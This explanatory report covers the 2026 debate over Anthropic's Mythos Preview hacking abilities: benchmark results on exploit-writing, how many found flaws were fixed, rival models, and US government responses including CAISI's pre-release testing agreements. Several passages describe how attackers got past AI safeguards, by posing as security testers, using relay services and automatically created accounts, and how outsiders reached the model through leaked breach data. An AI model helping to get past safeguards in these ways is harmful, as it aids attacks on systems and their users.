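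A reader then asked whether the models could tell when someone had fixed the flaw. Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only one was right every time, and three reported a flaw in all three runs. A model that keeps reporting a fixed flaw is of little use by itself, since it would overwhelm the software's maintainers with false alarms.

Semgrep, another company that makes tools for scanning code, used a method closer to Anthropic's. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, whose author has worked in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), reports that Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and some open models the right file and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. They mostly failed even after Semgrep pointed them to the exact function.

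Fort's next experiment at least partly answered the objection about hand-picked code. In *System Over Model*, Fort described a simple scanner that works through a program file by file. A cheap model writes notes on each file, uses them to look for flaws, and then argues against its own findings to weed out mistakes. Fort tried it with six models on the full 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Two models found the flaw in all three runs, and the other four found it in one or two. All the runs on the repaired file produced only one false alarm.

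The scanner also checked about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel and flagged hundreds of possible flaws. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants and reported several to FreeBSD, whose maintainers confirmed at least one. All the computing for the project cost under $100.

Semgrep's models probably failed where Fort's succeeded because Fort had written the scanner's instructions around common memory errors, and the FreeBSD flaw is a textbook example of one. Fort's main claim, that the system around a model matters as much as the model, seems right for flaws of that type, and it weakens any suggestion that only Mythos could have found them. But Fort didn't report that the scanner had found the OpenBSD flaw, and none of the cheap models had to produce a working exploit. Fort conceded that the cleverest step in Anthropic's FreeBSD exploit did set Mythos apart.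 That step split the attack across 15 messages because it was too big for one.

### The comparison with GPT-5.5

On the day AISI published its retest, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that AISI had found GPT-5.5 and Mythos comparable, and that GPT-5.5 was generally available. He argued that if the public already had an equally good hacking model and no wave of disasters had followed, it was hard to see why Mythos needed to stay restricted.

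The comparison was fair for the version of Mythos that AISI tested first. The later version did better, and Epoch AI found that much of the difference did not show on older tests because both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch combined about 15 sets of cyber tests, most of them about writing exploits, into a single index. On that index, the version released to Glasswing members was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The plausible ranges are wide, at three to 13 months for Mythos and one to five for GPT-5.5.

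The clearest evidence comes from tests in which the model is given a known flaw and has to build a working attack. On 22 May, Anthropic's researchers published results from two such tests and a third in which the model also had to find the flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) begins with ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives the flawed version and the repair, and has to build an exploit. A program then checks how far the exploit gets, from a basic crash to running any code the attacker likes.

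Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model on the public scoreboard fully exploited any. It managed two, and only with the help of special software built around it. One of Mythos Preview's exploits particularly impressed Lee, who had once discussed the same plan with another expert. The two had dismissed it as too complex.

The other two tests gave similar results. On ExploitGym, a collection of 898 real flaws assembled by a team from several universities, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within two hours and Opus 4.6 on 15. Asked to find and exploit flaws in 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), Mythos Preview stole a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model Anthropic tested.

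Outside researchers designed ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which lessens the usual concern about Anthropic running its own models in these trials. ExploitBench's designers also verified Anthropic's results and the records of what the model did. The smart-contract test deserves less weight, because Anthropic helped create it and compared only its own models.

XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, also called it "a major advance" at finding possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, XBOW added that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper and probably the better choice for most purposes. Schneier's comparison therefore holds for general hacking, such as working through a poorly defended network, but Mythos was well ahead at turning a flaw into a working attack, the ability that had worried Anthropic most.

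### The Firefox exploits and the missing defences

Some critics disputed Anthropic's most famous figure, the 181 working exploits for Firefox. Nearly all of them used the same two flaws, although the number makes it sound as if there were 181 different ways into the browser. The critics also complained that Opus 4.6 had found the crashes Mythos started from, but this is a weak objection because the test was meant to measure exploitation.

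Mythos Preview still beat the older and smaller Sonnet 4.6 after Anthropic removed the two flaws, although a stronger version of the criticism claims the reverse. Sonnet 4.6 did improve. Anthropic suspected that it had been wasting effort on the two best flaws, which it could recognise but couldn't exploit, and turned to easier ones when they were gone. Mythos's rate of complete success reportedly fell from 72% to under 5%. The test shows that the model reliably finds the weakest point and breaks through it, but not that it can exploit most of what it is given.

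Critics were also right that the test had left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences. ExploitBench partly addresses this by keeping one of Chrome's inner defences switched on, and Mythos Preview got past that defence on more than half of the flaws. Even complete success on ExploitBench is roughly equivalent to controlling one browser tab, so an attacker would still need to escape Chrome's outer sandbox to reach the rest of the computer. The main ExploitGym results came from runs with several defences switched off. These public tests don't show whether Mythos can build a complete attack through a browser's defences, as Anthropic said in April it could.

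### The commercial motive

Anthropic stood to gain from the alarm. Glasswing members would pay five times the price of Opus 4.6 once their free credits ran out, and calling a product too dangerous to sell to everyone is effective advertising. The Decoder reported that critics saw the limited release as a marketing exercise or a sign that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers. They recalled that OpenAI had made similar claims in 2019 about GPT-2, which now looks harmless.

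Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust its descriptions of Mythos and to prefer independent measurements where they exist. That interest doesn't explain AISI's results, because AISI wasn't selling a product.

Some of the critics also had interests at stake. AISLE competes in the same market. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Schneier, who dismissed Mythos as "marketing hype" in a video, apparently advises AISLE and relied mainly on its research. These interests don't make AISLE's experiments wrong, and Fort published the full transcripts so that others could check them.

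### What defenders found with it

Benchmarks can only suggest how a model will perform on real software. Two weeks after the launch, Mozilla announced that it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found 22 earlier in the year. In total, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Mozilla thought the model was as good as an elite human researcher, though the model hadn't discovered any new kind of flaw.

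Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, a small program that transfers data and runs on an enormous number of devices. One was a real vulnerability of low severity and the other four were false alarms. Earlier AI tools had found a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview worked better than those tools, and called the affair "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

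The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because people and AI tools had already gone over curl's code many times, so there was probably little left to find, and curl does far less than a browser. But Epoch AI also concluded, less flatteringly for Anthropic, that if earlier tools had already cleaned up curl, earlier models must have been very good at finding flaws.

Mozilla's number is hard to interpret because Anthropic gave Glasswing's members free credits, and a company that suddenly spends far more on searching will find more flaws with almost any decent model. Epoch AI counted serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise must come from the extra searching. Palo Alto Networks, one of the launch partners, said that less than three weeks with the newest models had equalled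 a year of penetration testing, but it was using OpenAI's models as well as Mythos. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with an older model given the same budget and the same code.

Experts therefore disagree about what the main advance is. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says it is in discovering unknown flaws, while Epoch AI says it is in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI has the better evidence, because the exploit tests give every model the same flaws to work on, while the discovery figures reflect both the model's skill and the partners' spending. Epoch AI did credit Mythos with fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious, which could matter a great deal in practice because a person has to check each report.

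### How much was fixed

Finding flaws improves security only if developers fix them. In May, Anthropic said that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to the researcher Patrick Garrity, cited by Jai Vijayan in the security magazine Dark Reading in September, the finders had disclosed only about 10% of the flaws discovered with Mythos, and developers had fixed fewer than 1%.

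According to Anthropic, open-source maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws it had reported to them by 2 November. This probably doesn't conflict with Garrity's count, which compared the repairs with all the flaws discovered, not just those reported to maintainers. If only a tenth of the discovered flaws had been reported, fixing 1% of the total would mean fixing 10% of those reported.

Either way, most of the flaws were still open months after Anthropic withheld the model to give defenders time. Vijayan blamed a shortage of people, who still do most of the confirming and repairing. On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that checks open-source projects and sends their maintainers reports that no human has reviewed first. Anthropic argued that such reports had improved a lot since the start of the year. If so, skipping human review removes one bottleneck, but maintainers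 still have to write and test the repairs.

### How quickly other models caught up

The value of the head start depended on how long Mythos stayed ahead. By mid-May, GPT-5.5 had matched AISI's first result for Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones". But OpenAI is a well-funded American company with its own safeguards, and Anthropic was more worried about models without safeguards.

Open-weight models raise that problem directly. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers in the trained model, so anyone can run a copy privately and strip out its refusals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in late June that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about equal to leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. Graphistry suspected Z.ai of training it on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude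 Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios.

Government testers were less impressed. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, on a measure that covers much more than hacking. On hacking alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

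Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that it had completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts in a joint test by AISI and CAISI. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it three months earlier, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference isn't large. AISI said Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it and gives it initial access, which is almost the same description it had given of Mythos. Moonshot later published the model's weights.

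In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at Mythos's level would be widely available in six to 12 months. That forecast now looks too slow for attacks on weakly defended networks, but by July it had not yet come true for writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the leading American models had produced complete exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 had produced none.

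## How officials in Washington reacted in April 2026

Most of these tests came too late to guide officials in Washington, who had to decide what to do about Mythos in April. They had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own account, which was awkward because the Defense Department had formally declared the company a risk to national security five weeks before Mythos was announced.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

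Anthropic and the Trump administration had been on poor terms since early 2025. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, criticised Trump for rescinding Biden's executive order on AI. Trump officials disliked that the company had hired people from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had led CAISI when it was still the AI Safety Institute. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that suited it.

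The armed forces used Anthropic's models all the same. They had worked with Claude since 2024, and according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.)

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over what the military could do with Claude. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told senior staff in a memo that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The department wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. Anthropic accepted that with two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans at home and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough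 for such weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, an objection that could expire as models improve. It considered mass surveillance a violation of basic rights, however good the models became.

Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had never affected a government mission, but the department was thinking about future missions. According to an appeals court order reprinted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the existing rules permitted certain operations. The department also depended on Anthropic for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards. Its officials seem to have feared that the model or the company would refuse at a bad moment.

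The talks failed on 27 February. Trump posted an order for federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", and Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The United States went to war with Iran the next day. On 4 March, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026), the administration sent Anthropic two letters declaring it a supply-chain risk. One relied on a law that applies only to the Defense Department, and the other on a law that covers purchasing across the government. Officials normally reserve this label for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to spy on or sabotage American systems. Anthropic said no American company had ever publicly received it.

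The letters imposed narrower restrictions than the posts had threatened. Contractors could no longer use Claude for Defense Department work, but they could keep using it for other customers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the vast majority of Anthropic's customers would notice no difference. He offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it switched to other products, and apologised for the angry tone of a leaked internal message. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began to remove Claude from its systems.

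Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in a federal court in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, the day Fortune revealed the existence of Mythos, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked both Trump's ban and the Pentagon's label while the case continued. Associated Press' *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’* (2026) quotes her view that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude". She thought the government had instead set out to punish Anthropic for disagreeing with it.

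On 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, three appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the company's label under the government-wide law. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them for later. For the time being, they decided that a court telling the military how to buy AI during a war would be worse than a company's financial losses.

Lin considered whether the government had probably broken the law, while the appeals judges considered who would suffer more while the case continued. Lin's legal reasoning is hard to fault, since a supplier that openly refuses certain jobs may inconvenience its customer but isn't acting like a saboteur. She ruled in August that the blacklisting was illegal, but the Defense Department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products anyway.

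In April, an agency that wanted to use Mythos couldn't easily tell whether it was allowed to. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) described the wider ban as still blocked, while Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had insisted that the designation was "in full force and effect". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense that lawyers disagreed about whether Lin's order applied to the government-wide label.

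### The meeting with the banks

The first senior officials to act publicly were Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell. On Tuesday 7 April, within hours of Anthropic's announcement, they summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the only bank among Project Glasswing's named partners, couldn't attend. Many of the others were already in Washington for an industry meeting, so the summons was a little less dramatic than it sounds.

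Accounts of Bessent and Powell's concerns come mostly from unnamed people who knew about the discussion. They told Bloomberg that the two men wanted the banks to understand the dangers of Mythos and similar future models, and to protect their systems. Regulators class all the banks at the meeting as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could damage the whole financial system. Some of the sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about this risk and not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. That seems right, since the Federal Reserve makes its own decisions and had no part in the quarrel.

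Anthropic hadn't shown Mythos attacking a bank. The closest example in its technical post was a browser attack that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Officials inferred the threat to banks from the model's general hacking ability, which was sensible enough because every bank runs on the operating systems and browsers that Anthropic said the model could break into.

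Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting in a Fox News interview quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He said Bessent brought the bankers over and, with Powell, "went through the cyber risks". He also said there was "definitely a sense of urgency" and that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out".

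That last remark is odd because Anthropic had presented the decision as its own, and the draft that leaked in March already included a plan to let defenders use the model first. If Hassett was right, the government had an informal say over the release of an AI model weeks before anyone reported that it was considering such a role. More likely, Anthropic had already made the choice and he was portraying it as a concession to the White House. Either way, a senior official had said on television, with evident approval, that a company should wait for the government before releasing its product.

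Several of the banks soon began testing Mythos, reportedly at the urging of Bessent and Powell. Foreign regulators reacted similarly. The Bank of Canada met Canada's large lenders on 10 April, the Bank of England planned to raise the matter with British banks and insurers, and authorities in India, Japan and Australia held meetings over the following weeks. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access.

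### The agencies ask for the model

A week after warning the banks, the Treasury wanted access to Mythos. PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, which relies on a Bloomberg report with one unnamed source, says that the department's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, hoped to get the model within days and use it to look for vulnerabilities. The reasoning was the same as for Project Glasswing. Corcos had also told his staff to prepare for threats from powerful AI systems.

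On the same day, 14 April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed officials at the Cabinet departments. He works at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage money. Agencies had been asking OMB whether they could use Mythos. *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, reports that Barbaccia replied that OMB was setting up protections that would allow them to begin using it.

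When the email became public, OMB played it down. A spokesperson told Nextgov that the office wasn't planning to change its policy on access (*OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies,'* 2026). Barbaccia had written in the email that the administration was talking to industry and intelligence partners about safeguards for "potentially releasing a modified version of the model". So OMB was preparing for a decision it hadn't made, and the spokesperson could truthfully deny that it was giving agencies access.

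Two unnamed officials went further, telling Axios in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that the White House and Anthropic were already discussing terms. Even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could strengthen national security, or damage it if the wrong people got hold of them, and they now saw a risk in leaving Anthropic out of government.

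### The White House meeting of 17 April

On Friday 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, at the White House, and Bessent joined them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026), published that day, says the meeting took place "today", though some later accounts date it a day earlier.

The official statements were friendly but gave few details and announced no commitments. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and said the two sides had discussed working together, along with "shared approaches and protocols" for the challenges of spreading the technology. It planned similar conversations with other AI companies. Anthropic listed cybersecurity, America's lead in AI and AI safety as shared priorities. Trump told reporters "I have no idea" when they asked about the meeting.

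In Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), an unnamed Trump adviser said that everyone had been complaining, so the matter had gone to Wiles, who would hear Amodei out, work out how much of it was nonsense and find a way forward. The article also reports that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic separate from the company's dealings with the rest of the government. According to an unnamed source familiar with his thinking, Bessent accepted that Anthropic was a private company but believed "there is a role for government to play here".

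One official complained that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and said it was working. Another claimed that every agency except the Defense Department wanted to use the company's products. The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic did benefit from the alarm when it badly needed allies in Washington. But the company had been warning officials privately since March, and by mid-April agencies were asking for access.

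The White House also said the participants had discussed how to balance innovation with "ensuring safety". Ten months earlier, the Commerce Department had removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing office.

### Who had Mythos and who didn't

Two days after the meeting, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was already using Mythos Preview. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. One of the sources said that other parts of the department were using the model too.

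No official confirmed that the NSA was using Mythos. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, the NSA didn't respond, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Axios couldn't say how the NSA was using the model, though most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws.

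The government was arguing in court at the time that relying on Anthropic endangered the military. If the NSA was only scanning its own systems, its use of the model contradicts that argument less than it seems to. Much of the department's complaint was that Claude might refuse an order or that Anthropic might object to one, and neither is likely when an agency checks its own software. The label is harder to defend, because anyone who really believed that Anthropic might sabotage American systems would not have let its model look for weak points in an intelligence agency's systems.

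Anthropic had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on Mythos, but the agency couldn't use the model itself, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), published on 21 April. CISA had perhaps the best claim of any agency to access, because the companies that run power plants, water systems and banks look to it for warnings about new threats.

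Axios found no clear reason, but CISA had little capacity to take on anything new. It had lost more than a third of its staff under the second Trump administration, and Trump had proposed cutting up to $707 million more from its budget. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told members of Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The administration had been shifting influence over cyber policy to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who runs a small White House office (ONCD). Cairncross was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies, and the Treasury was also holding talks.

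CAISI had reportedly been testing Mythos too. If all these reports are right, two weeks after the announcement a spy agency and a testing office could use the model, but the main civilian defender could not. No one seems to have planned this. Anthropic chose who got access, and which agencies got in depended on how quickly they asked and how well placed they were.

On the same day, Bloomberg reported that several people not on Anthropic's list had been using Mythos since 7 April, the day of the announcement. They belonged to a private Discord channel and had reportedly gained access using details from a data breach at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with people to help train their models.

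This was embarrassing for Anthropic. It had no filters blocking dangerous requests from Glasswing's members, so the main protection was keeping everyone else out of Mythos, and that had failed on the first day. If a few members of a chat channel could get in by following up someone else's data breach, a foreign intelligence service presumably could too. Officials who were already uneasy about leaving the matter to a private company now had one more reason to want some say in how Anthropic and its competitors handled such models.

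### The four-day director

In April, the Commerce Department picked the AI researcher Collin Burns to run CAISI. He had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. He was out after four days, apparently because of his connection with Anthropic, even though the White House was repairing relations with the company at the time.

*Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* (Hansen) cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the conservative Daily Signal on 23 April. Mitchell adds that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose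 somebody else. The article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but the Daily Signal later removed that statement.

The two versions differ on whether Burns had started the job, but they agree that the department chose him and dropped him within days. Only the Post explains why; the department didn't give Mitchell a reason. The Post's explanation is easy to believe because this happened during a legal battle with Anthropic. It is strange, though, that anyone had to "realise" where Burns came from, since his LinkedIn profile listed his previous job. Probably the Commerce Department knew and didn't mind, and the White House objected when it found out afterwards.

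CAISI tests Anthropic's models, so the department could reasonably have objected that a director who had just left the company would have to judge the work of recent colleagues, but it didn't make that argument. A rule against people from Anthropic would make it harder for CAISI to recruit the leading AI researchers the Action Plan called for, because only a handful of companies employ people who have built frontier models.

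His replacement, Chris Fall, was a much safer choice. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office. He had then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. A Commerce Department spokesperson said Fall would provide the scientific leadership needed for "evaluating frontier AI models". He knew how federal science agencies work and how they deal with the military, which matters because CAISI has to borrow much of its expertise from other departments. He took over less than two weeks before CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

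### From a ban to talk of vetting

By the end of April, the White House was looking for a way around its own blacklisting of Anthropic, two months after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using all of the company's products. Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026), published on 29 April and based on unnamed sources, describes draft guidance that would let those agencies bypass the supply-chain label and adopt Anthropic's new models, including Mythos. A draft executive action might have achieved part of this.

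Officials were also thinking about models that no agency had bought. In late April they briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and on 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering whether to vet new AI models before their release. The White House had not announced a policy, but the idea would have seemed out of character for this administration a few months earlier.

Vetting a model before release because it might help hackers is at least the beginning of national security regulation, the kind Lutnick had complained about when he renamed CAISI. The administration's main promise to AI companies had been to get out of their way. Sacks had treated warnings like Anthropic's as a trick to bring in rules, but by April the Treasury secretary was passing such a warning to the country's biggest banks.

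The change was less complete than that contrast suggests, because testing was already in the Action Plan before Mythos. But developers could decline those tests, while vetting implies that the government examines a model before the company releases it. That gives officials at least some influence over the timing and perhaps the power to block a release. The executive order that Trump signed in June did not go that far and kept the scheme voluntary.

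It's also hard to say how many people in the administration had changed their minds. Officials said little on the record beyond Hassett's interviews and a polite statement about a meeting, and those who described their fears in detail did so anonymously. The Pentagon kept fighting Anthropic in court, and, if the Post is right, somebody in the White House removed a director of CAISI over the feud. Bessent and Wiles seem to have been moving towards Anthropic faster than the rest of the government. Nearly every agency wanted the product, which greatly helped their side of the argument.

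## What Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to on 5 May

On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their new models before release. This only added three companies to CAISI's existing voluntary scheme, though press reports often confused it with the vetting that the White House was considering.

Neither the government nor the companies have published the agreements. Outsiders know about them mostly from NIST's roughly 300-word announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and a Microsoft blog post.

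### The provisions

The main provision lets government scientists examine a model before the public can use it. NIST wrote that the agreements "enable" such evaluations, but didn't say that a company must hand over every new model or wait for the results before releasing one. Early access gives a developer who learns that its model can write working exploits time to add filters, retrain the model or restrict who gets it. After release, attackers can start using the model the same day, and nobody can recall the weights if the developer has published them.

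The agreements also cover assessment after release. Companies keep updating their models, and a later version can be much more capable, as AISI found when it retested Mythos Preview. The released version also has its safeguards switched on, so testers can check whether they work in practice.

CAISI and the companies will do "targeted research" together on measuring AI abilities and on AI security. NIST named no projects.

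NIST gave two purposes for the information the two sides share, but didn't promise to tell the public anything. The first is "voluntary product improvements", meaning that CAISI reports a weakness and the company decides whether to fix it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handled the security problems that CAISI and AISI found in 2025 this way. The second is to help the government understand what AI can do and how American developers compare with foreign ones. That has less to do with safety, but it probably helps explain why an administration preoccupied with China wanted the agreements.

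Testing can also take place in classified settings, because the testers need secret knowledge to answer some questions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Gold the example of whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Most of a developer's staff couldn't check that, since they aren't allowed to see the information. Nuclear weapons raise a similar problem, because only someone who knows how to build one can tell whether the model's advice would work.

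According to NIST, the agreements were also "drafted with the flexibility required to rapidly respond" to progress in AI. This is sensible, since a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. It also suggests that CAISI and each company have to decide a lot separately for each model.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI has too few staff to cover hacking, nerve agents and nuclear physics on its own, so it borrows specialists through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* dates the taskforce to November 2024 and lists its founding members, including the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

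The taskforce's member agencies develop tests together, assess risks and stage practice attacks on models. Their subjects include hacking, critical infrastructure, conventional military abilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Under the May agreements, evaluators from these agencies may join CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, described TRAINS as a new body that would evaluate the companies' models itself. TRAINS was already 17 months old, so the article made the policy look newer than it was. NIST's wording also makes TRAINS sound more like a pool of experts around CAISI than a separate testing office.

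*The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026), a column for the legal site Lawfare, makes a good argument for this kind of arrangement, which is that no single agency has all the expertise needed to review AI models. The NSA, for example, knows a great deal about hacking, but chemical and biological weapons aren't really its field. But membership of the taskforce doesn't guarantee access to any particular model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a founding member, reportedly still couldn't use Mythos two weeks before the announcement.

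### Why testers want models without safeguards

NIST wrote that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. To find out how much a model could help an attacker who got past its safeguards, testers need a version that doesn't refuse requests. To find out how hard the safeguards are to get past, they need the version that the company plans to sell.

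The Chinese group that used Claude Code in 2025 got past its safeguards by posing as security testers. Uren summarised a Google report from May 2026 on hackers who had built systems for getting past safeguards, with relay services that hid their identity and software that opened new accounts automatically. They moved from one free trial to the next, so the AI companies paid for much of this. If determined attackers can routinely get past safeguards, a test of the model with its refusals in place will understate the danger.

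But a model without safeguards is also the version a thief would most want. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that several federal officials had questioned early government access because it could become a target for foreign spies. The article didn't name the officials, but their worry is reasonable given how quickly outsiders got into Mythos. NIST hasn't said whether these models stay on the companies' computers or move to the government's.

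### What the companies said

Microsoft was the only one of the three to describe its agreement in any detail. It said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it would work with CAISI on "adversarial assessments", tests that look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a system. It compared them to checking whether a car's airbags and brakes work in dangerous conditions. The two sides would develop shared datasets, methods and workflows so that different testers could repeat an evaluation and get comparable results. The research would also build on Microsoft's tools for detecting tampered models.

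The company said it already tests its own systems but wanted governments involved because it believed that judging national security risks takes knowledge that only bodies like CAISI and AISI, and the agencies they work with, have. It promised to apply what it learned to its products and to share some of the lessons, but it didn't promise to delay a product if CAISI found a problem.

Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the AI Security Institute (AISI) at the same time. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* is even shorter than NIST's announcement, but it lists how chatbots affect people who talk to them in "sensitive contexts", a subject NIST's leaves out. Such contexts probably include conversations with a user in distress. The difference fits the narrower remit that Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025.

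Google declined to comment when Rozen and Soni asked about the agreements, and xAI didn't immediately respond. Neither company appears to have described its terms since, so it's unclear whether all three signed the same text, or whether Google and xAI also agreed to joint research, as Microsoft did.

### How CAISI tested a DeepSeek model

CAISI doesn't publish its evaluations of unreleased American models, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published four days before the announcement, gives a good idea of its methods. CAISI examined the Chinese model in April 2026, running the published weights itself on rented cloud computers.

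The evaluation used nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The hacking test consisted of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks from a training platform at Arizona State University. Each model used a simple program to run commands and read the results, and all had the same budget. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with two models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but not with Mythos Preview.

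| Model | Hacking tasks | Converting software to another language | A mathematics contest | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 78% | 100% | 1,260 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 60% | 92% | 999 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% (estimated) | 44% | 97% | 800 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32% | 41% | 90% | 749 |

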